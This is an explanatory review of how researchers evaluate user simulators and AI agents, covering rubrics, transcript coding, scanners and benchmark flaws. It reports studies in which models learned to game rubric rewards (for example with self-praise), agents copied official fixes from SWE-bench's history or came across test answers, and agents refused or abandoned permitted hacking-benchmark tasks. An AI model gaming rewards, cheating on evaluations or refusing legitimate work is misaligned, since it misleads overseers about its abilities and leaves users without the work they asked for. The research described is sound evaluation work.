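A researcher who chooses criteria after reading the speeches may, even unintentionally, favour the ones the speeches meet. Writing the rubric first prevents this. If each criterion also quotes the brief, other people can check whether it fairly reflects what the simulator had to do.

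Fixed criteria also make runs comparable. Jain and Sandhu tested all seven simulators with the same tasks, agent and rubric, so they could reasonably recommend Gemma 31B to anyone on a budget, which came within two points of the best score at less than a third of the cost. The comparison would have been much less informative if they had looked for different faults in each simulator.

The separation between writing and scoring isn't perfect. Claude Opus 4.8 saw a sample conversation before it wrote each set of criteria, although it was instructed not to treat the sample as a model of correct behaviour. One of the researchers audited ten tasks and 50 further criteria and judgements, which led to two changes in the procedure. The researchers left Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 out of the comparison of simulators because both had contributed to the rubric.

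### Actions the rubric missed

Jain and Sandhu also tested their rubric against a mechanical check. In the phone-support tasks, the customer sometimes has to do something to the phone, and a program can check the record for whether it happened. The program found that the simulator had skipped a required action in 54 of 658 conversations. In 23 of those 54, the simulator had passed every criterion in the rubric.

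Some of these misses were grading errors, since in 20 of the 54 conversations the grader had applied a directly relevant criterion and passed it. Counting the skipped actions as failures would change the simulators' phone-support scores by 0.9 to 7.0 points but wouldn't change their ranking. The rubric therefore seems adequate for ranking these simulators, but a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a particular conversation followed the brief. The check also doesn't show how often the rubric misses other problems, such as invented facts.

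Using Claude Opus 4.8 as both author and grader adds to the risk. If it misreads a brief, it may write a criterion based on that misreading and then grade by it. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria and could catch the bad one, but it didn't review the grades. The grader did not obviously favour its own family of models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third overall and passed only 47.4% of the phone-support episodes. Only one person did the audit. Agreement among several people who didn't know the grades would be stronger evidence.

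Failures that nobody anticipated are harder to detect, because the rubric has no criterion for them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a rubric can leave out. The researchers trained a model to score well on rubrics for medical questions, then had three strong models judge its answers against those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

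Criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing this balance would help, so the imbalance is a likely but unproven explanation.

Persona rubrics can easily have the same fault. If the bus-hearing rubric gives points for mentioning night shifts, tiredness and patients, a nurse who fits all three into two minutes gets the best score. UserProxyBench partly avoids this because many of its criteria prohibit something. A simulator that said nothing would pass those prohibitions, so the rubric also needs its criteria about withheld information and unfinished goals.

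### When the rubric becomes a training reward

Developers also use rubrics in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many outputs, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learns whatever raises the score, including *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in the rubric or the judge.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward hacking by planting known flaws in the reward. They scored each answer with an ordinary judge, then added a bonus if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. When the bonus was for self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before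 training. The planted flaws were artificial, but real judges are known to have similar biases.

A more accurate judge reduces the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the cases they analysed, the criterion had two requirements and the judge credited it when the response met only one. At the bus hearing, "names the 5:07 and explains why she needs it" should therefore be two criteria.

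In role-play training, the plausible default itself can earn the reward. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, repeatedly saw rewards rise while models kept producing stock lines that would suit many characters. Their remedy works like an ablation at every word. For each word (or part of a word) in a reply, they compare the model's uncertainty about what comes next with and without the character's profile:

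*s* = *H*(without the profile) − *H*(with the profile)

Here *H* is *entropy*, which is 0 when the model is certain of the next word and rises as the probability spreads over more words. If *s* is far from 0, the profile has influenced that point in the reply. Training gives words at such points up to 20% more weight in replies that scored well and up to 10% less in replies that scored badly. The table shows scores for fidelity to the character on a role-play benchmark.

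| Model | Before training | Standard training | Profile-weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7 | 34.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 34.5 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 35.1 | 34.0 |

Standard training raised the benchmark's overall score for all three models but lowered character fidelity for two of them. Profile weighting reversed both losses, though it only returned Qwen2.5-7B to its original level. For Llama, it did slightly worse than standard training. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The trained models also used a new reasoning prompt, so the changes from the first column don't come from training alone.

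Xu and colleagues acknowledge that entropy can miss some effects of a profile. Suppose the next word is the nurse's vote, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% without the profile and 10% with it. The profile has reversed the likely vote, and the total variation distance is 0.80, but the entropy is the same in both cases, so *s* is 0. Entropy may be convenient for training, but a test of responsiveness should compare the probabilities directly.

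User simulators can exploit rubrics too. If training rewards a simulator for conveying everything in its brief, it can paraphrase the whole brief in its first message. Gul and colleagues discouraged this by giving the judge a more detailed brief than the simulator had, so that paraphrasing alone scored badly. This suits training that aims for variety, but not a test of whether the simulator used its brief, because the score partly depends on details the simulator can only guess.

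They also tried to reward natural behaviour, and measured success by the share of conversations that at least one of three detectors classified as human. With no reward for naturalness, the share was 42.0%. It fell to 14.0% when a model judge rated naturalness from 1 to 5 and training rewarded high ratings, and was 24.5% when the judge compared simulated conversations with real ones. The best result, 71.8%, came from rewarding the simulator for fooling a detector that they retrained every 25 steps. Two of the three detectors used to measure success resembled the one used in training, which favours this method. However, the four approaches ranked in the same order on the third, an independent detector called Pangram.

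Changing the rubric during training may help in a similar way. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model never had a fixed set of criteria to exploit. Removing 30% to 50% worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training. Neither approach can supply a criterion for a failure that nobody has thought of, which is one reason to also read some transcripts.

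### A character with something to hide

A rubric that rewards characters for showing their traits makes sense only if they have no reason to hide them. *MafiaPersona* (2026) gives them a reason by having seven agents with assigned personas play Mafia, a party game in which some players have a secret role and the others try to identify them from what they say. Players who reveal their traits are less likely to survive, so a nervous character has good reason to sound calm. A criterion such as "sounds anxious" would penalise a player for hiding its nerves well.

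In practice, the models hid nervousness poorly. A highly neurotic persona raised nervousness scores by 1.80 to 4.07 standard deviations in models from five companies. If the scores follow a bell curve, even the smallest of these shifts would put about 96% of the nervous players above the comparison group's average. The persona clearly affected the output, but a person with the same temperament might have hidden their nervousness better.

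Other traits were less visible. In 697 records of the models' reasoning, the researchers found signs of personas that the players had kept out of their speech, which a rubric applied only to speech would miss. Reading the reasoning helps, but it is uncertain evidence, as are a model's other explanations of its decisions. Two independent methods of identifying the personas agreed only 26.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so at least one of them was unreliable.

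Before running the games, the researchers recorded 102 predictions about how the personas would affect particular behaviours, and 65.7% of these matched the results. A rubric based on the predictions would have counted the other third as failures. Some might have been real failures to follow the persona, but for others the researchers may have guessed wrong about how such a person would act under pressure.

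One solution is to score a decision that the character can make without revealing anything. Suppose the nurse's manager is at the bus hearing, and the nurse doesn't want to seem to complain about her shift. She might then speak only about the community and fail the criteria about the 5:07 and her journey home. But if the vote is secret, she still has good reason to vote for the early run. The researcher can then give the nurse a car, keep the manager in the room, and check whether the nurse votes for the early run less often.

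## Coding transcripts after the run

Researchers use post-hoc coding partly to find failures that a rubric's author didn't anticipate. The method comes from *content analysis*, which social scientists use to turn interviews, news articles and other texts into counts. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the *unit* that gets a label, such as a sentence, a turn or a whole conversation.
2. Read a sample of transcripts and note what recurs.
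3. Write a *codebook*, which gives each code a definition, rules for what to include and exclude, and examples.
4. Have at least two people code the same transcripts without seeing each other's labels.
5. Measure their agreement, for example with kappa, then settle the disagreements and rewrite the rules that caused them.
6. Freeze the codebook and apply it to transcripts that nobody used in writing it.

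The last step guards against categories that fit only the transcripts they came from. Suppose a researcher reads speeches written under two different notices, comes up with 20 codes and compares how often each occurs. If the notice affected none of them and the codes are independent, there is still a 64% chance that at least one difference will be statistically significant at the 5% level. A chance difference will probably disappear in fresh speeches.

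### A code for the bus hearing

Suppose a researcher wants to count how many of the nurse's speeches draw on the transit notice. The notice cancels the 5:07 bus from Tellwick Rise and offers a shuttle that passengers must book by 19 March. The codebook entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Code | Uses a fact found only in the notice |
| Unit | One speech |
| Include | Exact details from the notice, and paraphrases that a reader could trace to it |
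| Exclude | Anything in the persona, the instructions or an earlier speech at the hearing, and anything easy to guess from these |
| Clear case | "I can't book a shuttle by 19 March when I don't get my shifts until April." |
| Borderline case | "There's a bus just after five that gets me home." Code as no, because the model could guess this from the end of her shift. |
| Non-case | "I finish at five and I have no car." Both facts are in the persona. |

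Coding the borderline case as "no" misses some speeches that used the notice, while coding it as "yes" counts some guesses as uses of it. Either rule is defensible if both coders follow it. The rule about earlier speeches matters too. Once another resident has mentioned the 5:07, the nurse may be repeating it, so coders need to see everything said before she speaks.

Coders should not see the persona assigned to the model. A coder who knows that the speaker works nights may read "I'm worn out" as a reference to her shift, though any speaker might say it. In a swap test, the researcher can mix the speeches from both notices, give coders a single list of facts from the two, and ask which facts each speech uses. The researcher looks up which notice the model had for each speech only after the coding is finished.

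Some codes, such as "contradicts the persona", seem to require coders to see the persona. Coders can instead record what the speaker claims, such as owning a car, and a program can compare those claims with the persona. Hiding the persona is never fully effective, since coders can infer a good deal about the speaker from a speech that begins "I come off shift at five".

### Seven steps for large sets of transcripts

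Transcripts from AI agents are often too long and too numerous for people to read in full. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks, many with transcripts as long as a novel. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend doing most of the coding with a *scanner*, a program or language model that searches transcripts for a pattern. Their example is about agents that did worse than expected on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges.

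1. **Define the purpose.** They wanted to know whether something other than lack of ability had lowered the scores.
2. **Prepare the transcripts.** They removed incomplete runs and put the rest in a consistent format, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. **Explore.** They read some low-scoring runs and found agents that declined key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway.
4. **Refine the question.** The general worry became a specific question about refusals, with signs to look for, such as "I'm not able to" or drifting into unrelated activity.
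5. **Develop a scanner.** They wrote definitions for four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal, in which the agent never attempts the task.
6. **Validate the scanner.** They compared its labels with human ones.
7. **Use the results.** A researcher can rerun the affected tasks, for example, or test whether some tasks provoke more refusals than others.

During the third step, they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrased refusals differently, especially across generations, and some refused clearly without any obvious keyword. Likewise, a search for "5:07" would miss a nurse who says "seven minutes past five".

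The scanner was a language model, because a language model can recognise such variants. It read whole transcripts, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript. Clarifying the prompt stopped this.

To validate a scanner, Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling transcripts from every category, including those in which the scanner found nothing. Otherwise the check can reveal false alarms but not misses. People then label the sample, ideally without seeing the scanner's labels or knowing what result the researcher expects. Judgements about tone or quality need several raters, but the team considered refusals clear enough for one researcher to label alone.

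On 400 samples, the scanner distinguished refusals from other runs with an F1 score of 0.998. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of flagged runs that were refusals with the share of refusals that were flagged. The scanner also chose the correct category out of the four 99.0% of the time. The paper identifies the scanner as GPT-5 but attributes these scores to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model they apply to.

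The validation also revealed agents that gave up and called the challenge unsolvable. The team widened the definition of "indirect refusal" to include these cases, then compared the scanner with the same validation set again. A fresh set would have been a better test. The wider definition is also debatable, because an agent that wrongly believes a challenge is impossible has made a mistake and may not have refused.

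### A simulated poetry class

Wu, Zhang and Lu (2026), in *A Simulation-Based Method for Testing Collaborative Learning Scaffolds*, coded discussions of classical Chinese poetry in which GPT-4o played a teacher and five students. The students' roles were leader, supporter, explainer, rebutter and summariser. In one condition, the students spoke directly. In the other, a prompt told them to think first about the poem, the teacher's instructions, the other students' comments and what unique insight they could offer. Both conditions covered the same ten tasks.

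One codebook had five yes-or-no codes for the quality of an utterance, such as whether it repeated earlier points or added a new idea. An utterance could do both, as when a student agreed with two classmates and then brought in another line of verse. A second codebook sorted the students' utterances into nine behaviours, such as planning, questioning and rebutting.

Two researchers coded 20% of the data. Their kappa was 0.75 for quality and 0.73 for behaviour. They then agreed on final labels and had GPT-4o code the same utterances. Its kappa with their labels was 0.80 for quality and 0.83 for behaviour. GPT-4o coded the rest, and the researchers reviewed the results. The table shows the average number of student utterances per task that received each label.

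| Code | Think first | Speak directly |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats earlier points | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| Adds a new idea | 13.5 | 9.1 |
| Elaborates a view | 3.9 | 11.3 |
| Rebuts someone | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Answers a question | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The students made about 23 utterances per task when they thought first and 25 when they didn't, so the difference in length explains little of this. All five differences remained significant after a correction for testing several codes. Utterances also differed by role. Among the students who thought first, 98% of the summariser's utterances repeated earlier points and only 9% added a new idea, while 81% of the leader's added one.

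This is good evidence that the outputs responded to the brief, but much weaker evidence that the scaffold would help real students, because the simulated students produced more new ideas after being prompted for unique insights. GPT-4o generated the students' dialogue and was also the main coder, so it may have counted as new whatever it tends to write when asked for something new.

The agreement figures may overstate how well coders agreed on the codes that distinguished the conditions. Coders marked almost every student utterance as fluent and relevant, and none as contradictory, so they could easily agree on those three codes. If Wu and colleagues pooled all five codes and the coders agreed perfectly on these three, an overall kappa of 0.75 would correspond to only about 0.40 for repetition and new ideas, the two quality codes on which the conditions differed. Reporting kappa separately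 for each code would show whether agreement on those two was that low.

### How simulated customers strayed from their goals

Coding can also show how a model failed to follow its brief. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave user simulators a list of travel bookings to make in order, with instructions for what to try when an option was unavailable. In one example, the customer was supposed to try Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, but the simulator asked for Friday when Monday was unavailable.

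A program counted a run as a success only if it produced exactly the expected booking requests, in the right order. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 72.6% of 500 runs with a standard prompt, and in 93.2% with a prompt that made it write down what it had tried and what to do next. Claude Opus 4.5 then read the failed runs and labelled every departure from the goal, using six codes:

- *Goal drift*: the customer skips a step, switches to a fallback too early or does tasks out of order.
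- *Dependency failure*: the customer forgets or misuses a detail from an earlier booking.
- *Misinterpretation*: the customer misreads the assistant's reply, for example by retrying a booking that has already succeeded.
- *Early termination*: the customer ends the conversation before finishing the list.
- *Incomplete arguments*: the customer leaves out a preference, such as the class of train ticket.
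- *Assistant error*: the assistant makes the wrong booking request or invents a result.

| | Standard prompt | Record-keeping prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 137 | 34 |
| Goal drift | 152 | 22 |
| Early termination | 136 | 34 |
| Dependency failure | 16 | 3 |
| Misinterpretation or incomplete arguments | 0 | 2 |

Goal drift fell from 1.1 cases per failed run to 0.6, so keeping a record made drift rarer even among failed runs. Early termination occurred in almost every failed run under both prompts, so it is nearly useless for explaining what went wrong. It may often be a consequence of drift, because a customer who skips the only available option can't finish the list. A codebook should state whether coders should record such consequences.

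Coding only the failures is often a serious flaw, because a behaviour common in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. It matters less here, since a run counted as successful only if every request was made in the right order. The coding could still have missed some departures from the prompt in successful runs, such as a customer revealing the whole list at once. A larger concern, which Teja and colleagues acknowledge, is that they never checked the model's labels against human labels.

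The labels also don't show what caused the drift. With the same simulator and the standard prompt, the success rate was 62.8% when the assistant reported only which task had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when it repeated the details of each attempt. Changing the assistant's wording prevented most of the failures in which the simulator lost its place, though someone reading the first set of transcripts would naturally blame the simulator.

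A code that is rare under one prompt can also become important under another. In another version of the prompt, the simulator had to list the options it had tried and those remaining, but not whether the last attempt had worked. In 252 of 500 runs, it booked a taxi and then kept asking for other cars. This fits the definition of misinterpretation, a code that Claude Opus 4.5 had hardly used.

### Reviewers who see the model's labels

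A person can check a model's labels faster than they can code transcripts from scratch, but the labels may influence their judgment, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) relied on this kind of review in *CUEing User Simulators* to classify why an airline or shop agent had failed with real and simulated customers.

Details of the survey and test software were first removed from the transcripts to limit bias. GPT-5.6 Terra then read 100 failed conversations and named the main cause of each failure. A researcher reviewed the labels, corrected mistakes, merged overlapping categories and sharpened the definitions. They repeated this with two more batches of 100, and in the last batch the researcher changed only one label. They then froze the 16 categories and used them for the remaining failures.

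Kantharuban and Mueller accurately call this a 99% non-correction rate, which is different from 99% agreement between independent coders. Suppose the researcher, working alone, would have labeled ten of the conversations differently, but accepts the model's label for nine of them after seeing it. The researcher would change only one label. *ROBoto2* (2025), which describes a tool for assessing clinical trials with a model's help, also acknowledges that its developers can count the labels experts change but can't rule out that the model influenced the rest.

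Anchoring is a particular risk when more than one label is reasonable. In one conversation, the simulated customer switched between several identities, and the agent disclosed another customer's orders. The final label was for the agent's disclosure. That works for testing the agent, but it leaves the simulated customer's flagrant break from its persona out of the count of simulator failures. A reviewer who first sees "data leakage" may not check whether the simulated customer also failed.

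*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers anchored on a model's suggestions when they saw them, and leaves open whether experts would be less susceptible. The simplest remedy is to show annotators the model's labels only after they have made their own judgement, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026). This keeps the human labels independent and still lets annotators use the model's labels to catch oversights. There, a model flagged "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a clue that the speaker was vegetarian, which the annotators had missed.

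### Correcting a rate for coding errors

Coding errors can distort a rate even if the coder is right most of the time. Here, *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the coder marks, and *specificity* is the share of other cases that the coder correctly leaves unmarked. Suppose a coder with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% marks 15% of speeches as breaking the persona. If the true rate is *p*, then:

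0.15 = 0.80 × *p* + 0.10 × (1 − *p*)

The first term is the real breaks that the coder catches, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for *p* gives the general correction:

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.05 / 0.70 ≈ 0.07

The true rate is therefore about 7%, less than half the observed 15%. Out of 1,000 speeches, about 71 break the persona, and the coder correctly marks 57 of them. The coder also wrongly marks 93 of the other 929, so most of the 150 marked speeches don't break the persona.

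A validation sample can hide this problem. If half of its speeches broke the persona, 89% of the marked speeches would be real breaks, compared with 38% here. Including many breaks in the sample is a good way to estimate sensitivity, but the share of marked speeches that are real breaks will be lower in ordinary transcripts, where breaks are rarer.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. The true rate would be about 1.5% if the specificity were 86% instead of 90%, and about 12% if it were 94%. A check on 100 speeches without breaks can't reliably distinguish between these specificities.

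### False differences between personas

Coding errors that are equally common for two personas shrink the measured difference between them. With the coder above, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 7. Unequal errors can create a difference where none exists.

Suppose the model breaks persona in 7% of its speeches, both as the nurse and as the resident beside the depot. The coder expects nurses to sound gentle, so he or she marks some of the nurse's drier complaints as breaks. Sensitivity is 80% for both personas, but specificity is 90% for the nurse and 97% for the resident. The observed rates are then 15% and 8%, and the model seems to break persona almost twice as often when playing the nurse. Collecting more speeches would only make this false difference look more certain.

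Error rates probably differ between personas, since Ghate and colleagues' model judge matched people's judgments much less often for the job interviewer than for the tutor. Researchers comparing personas should therefore validate the coder separately on each.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labels lead to wrong conclusions about differences between groups. They took 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, with human labels and with labels from 18 models. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference that the human labels didn't show, or missed or reversed one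 that the human labels did show. About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best models, and half were wrong with small ones.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem, since a result that moves from just inside the significance threshold to just outside it counts as wrong. Conclusions near the threshold were wrong almost 70% of the time. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also much weaker than today's best. But a model's accuracy on a task and the level of agreement among human annotators both predicted the risk poorly, so a researcher who reports a high kappa may still reach the wrong conclusion about two personas.

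Researchers can also easily get the result they want by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Researchers should therefore choose a scanner's model and prompt before they see how the personas compare.

### Combining human and model labels

A small random sample coded by people can correct a rate estimated from a much larger set of model labels. Suppose a scanner marks 15% of 2,000 speeches as breaking the persona. In a random sample of 200 of those speeches, it marks 16% and a person marks 8%. The scanner's rate is 8 points too high in the sample, so the researcher subtracts 8 points from 15% and gets 7%. Unlike the formula above, this method doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. To compare personas, the researcher draws a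 sample from each persona's speeches.

*Design-based supervised learning* extends this idea to regressions. *Confidence-driven inference* relies partly on the model's stated confidence to identify texts it has probably mislabelled, has people code more of those texts, and then adjusts for the uneven sampling. Baumann and colleagues found that both methods reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. The false-positive rate was about 10% with 100 human labels alone, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction.

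Discarding thousands of scanner labels can make an estimate more precise, as the bus hearing shows. With 200 human labels alone, the estimate of 7% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Adding labels from a scanner with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and correcting them by simple subtraction, raises the standard error to about 2.2 points because the correction is a noisy estimate. A scanner with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be well worth using, since it would lower the standard error to about 1 point.

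## Built-in rubrics and later coding compared

Built-in rubrics and later coding differ mainly in when someone fixes the categories, and most of their other differences follow from that.

| | Built-in rubric | Later coding |
|---|---|---|
| When the categories are fixed | Before the scored runs | After someone has read some transcripts |
| Failures it can find | Those the author foresaw | Unexpected ones too, if they leave a trace in the transcript |
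| Reliability | High for facts a program can look up, otherwise as good as the judge | As good as the codebook and the coders, and each new code needs its own check |
| Cost | Mostly in writing and testing the criteria | Grows with the number and length of the transcripts |
| Comparability across studies | Good if studies share tasks, rubric and judge | Poor unless studies share a codebook |
| Main risk | Gaming, because a model can learn to satisfy the criteria | Hindsight, because coders who know the results may find what they expect |

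The methods differ less in reliability than the table may suggest, because both often use a language model as the judge. A model that misses sarcasm will miss it whether the researcher wrote the criterion before or after the runs.

### Where the two methods overlap

A researcher can apply a fixed rubric to old transcripts. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool to search its past evaluations for cheating by AI agents. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a rubric that lists the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, gives examples of what to count and what to ignore, and includes an "other" category for anything new. Three models review each transcript and rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5.

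Public transcripts let outsiders do the same. SWE-bench, a test of software repair, had a loophole that let agents find the official fix in a project's version history. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, people could use the published logs to work out how much the loophole had affected the leaderboard.

A codebook that a researcher registers publicly before collecting new transcripts works much like a built-in rubric. The date of the codebook matters less than whether the people who chose its categories had already seen the results they would code.

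### Half of an airline test

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example of using transcripts to correct a built-in score. It re-examines tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, in which the agent must follow the airline's policy while serving a simulated customer.

They used a strict version of the usual success score, called pass^5, which estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task five times out of five. If an agent succeeded in *c*ᵢ of *n*ᵢ runs of task *i*, and there are *T* tasks, then:

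pass^5 = (1/*T*) Σ C(*c*ᵢ, 5) / C(*n*ᵢ, 5)

Here C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs out of *n*. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task would score only about 33%, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

The analysis went as follows:

1. They searched the logs of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse.
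2. They used these patterns to write a rubric for failed runs. It blames the benchmark only if the agent followed the policy, reasonably did what the customer asked, and failed because of a conflict in the answer key or an ambiguous instruction.
3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric.
4. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading, such as a booking whose date had already passed.

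In three of the tasks, ambiguous instructions led the simulated customer to make a mistake. One customer booked a new flight, one confused the direction of a flight, and one cancelled a booking instead of asking for a certificate. The built-in score counted the resulting failures against the agent.

Reviewers disagreed about two of these three tasks. *SABER*, by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025), separately examined tau-bench and flagged only the task with the confused flight direction. GPT-5 missed the mistaken cancellation, and Claude missed the new booking. This may be partly because the rubric has a category for ambiguous instructions but none for a customer who ignores clear ones.

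When Kirgis and colleagues left out the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original figure is 48% below the corrected one, so they claim the benchmark understated repeated success by nearly half.

The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the tasks left out. Wrong answer keys would produce such a low score, because an agent that behaves correctly would fail every time. But the score would also be low if the researchers had looked for faults mainly in tasks that agents fail. Even if every task had been sound, dropping the 25 hardest would have raised the average, to as much as 41.6%. The size of the increase is therefore weaker evidence that the tasks were faulty than the specific fault the researchers identified in each one.

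Most of those judgements are well supported. Kirgis and colleagues learned of the Amazon review only after finishing their own, and the two reviews matched on 41 of the 50 tasks (kappa = 0.64). Their final list also matched Claude's on 40 tasks and GPT-5's on 36, but this is weaker evidence because they checked the tasks after the models had flagged them.

The 40.0% is harder to interpret. It covers only the 25 remaining tasks, and nobody knows how agents would do on repaired versions of the others. The rubric also didn't cover successful runs, so it couldn't detect faults that let an agent pass when it should have failed. Correcting any such faults would lower the score.

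Kirgis and colleagues also examined 13 of the sound tasks in which the simulated customer is told to press for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. This comparison depends on the customers following their instructions. Any agent looks firm if the customer accepts the first refusal, so a researcher should also check how hard each customer pushed.

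### How often the simulated customer is at fault

Simulated customers make many mistakes that a success rate doesn't reveal. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to tau-bench, two annotators reviewed each conversation in a sample where GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. They found customer errors in 47 of 100 airline conversations, including 13 with critical errors, which made the task impossible to complete. In a new phone-support test, they found customer errors in 8 of 50 conversations, including 3 with critical errors. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the design of that test, which limits what the customer can do by giving it a small set of tools. Models newer than GPT-4.1 probably make fewer errors.

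Coding these errors can change how realistic a simulator seems. In Kantharuban and Mueller's study of airline and shop agents, the agent succeeded in 61% of conversations with people but only 22% with a simulator called UserLM. When they removed the failures that their coding attributed to the customer or the test environment, the rates rose to 75% and 70%, so most of the gap came from failures that were not the agent's fault.

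That adjustment is one-sided in the same way as the airline study. It removes failures, which can only raise the success rate, but keeps any successes that came easily because the customer was too helpful.

### Test answers in the prompt

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They searched the transcripts of 2,184 of these runs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find behaviour the user describes.

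The search exposed a serious flaw in an agent that came with the official tau-bench code. Some of the worked examples in the agent's prompt were tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard all their runs with this agent, which had cost about $1,000. The scores alone would not have revealed the leak, because a better agent would also have scored higher.

A persona prompt can leak in the same way. If the nurse's prompt includes a sample speech that mentions the 5:07 bus, the model can meet the criterion about that bus without using the transit notice.

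Kapoor and colleagues also found eight cases in which agents came across answers to AssistantBench, a test of web research, on Hugging Face or arXiv. Some agents didn't use what they found. GPT-4.1, for instance, saw an answer in a paper's summary and went on solving the task. A codebook should therefore have separate codes for seeing material and using it, though use is much harder to establish from a transcript.

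### Checking only the flagged transcripts

To validate the search, Kapoor and colleagues had people check at least 30 flagged runs for each of three rubrics. The *precision*, or share of flags that people confirmed as correct, was 87% on AssistantBench, 94% on tau-bench and 100% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure overall accuracy because misses are much harder to check in long transcripts.

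Precision measures false alarms but not misses. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 1,000 bus-hearing speeches for breaking the persona, and a person confirms 45 of them, so precision is 90%. The scanner has found 90% of all breaks if the other 950 speeches contain five, but only 32% if they contain 95. Rechecking the 50 flagged speeches can't show which is the case.

Reading a few unflagged speeches isn't enough to tell how many breaks the scanner misses. Even if a person reads 100 at random and finds no breaks, the true rate among unflagged speeches could still be about 3%. That would mean about 28 missed breaks, so the researcher could claim only that the scanner finds at least about 62% of breaks.

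### How well scanners find benchmark flaws

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) did check unflagged transcripts. They built scanners for four kinds of flaw: the agent can access the answer, a tool is broken, the task is easy to guess, or the instructions don't make the required answer format clear. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied the same prompts.

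For each benchmark in the final test, the researchers aimed to have people grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per flaw. This overrepresented flagged transcripts, so they weighted each graded transcript by the number of transcripts it represented. The table shows each scanner's sensitivity to real flaws and its specificity on sound transcripts.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4, sensitivity | GPT-5.4, specificity | Sonnet 4.6, sensitivity | Sonnet 4.6, specificity |
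|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is accessible | 70% | 84% | 42% | 95% |
| Tool is broken | 74% | 89% | 17% | 92% |
| Task is easy to guess | 93% | 86% | 44% | 94% |
| Answer format is unclear | 25% | 97% | 45% | 89% |

The scanners found problems that a check of the final answer would miss. In one CORE-Bench task, GPT-5.4 was supposed to run three scripts and read a label off the final plot, but it took the label from the plotting code instead. In a SWE-bench task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments.

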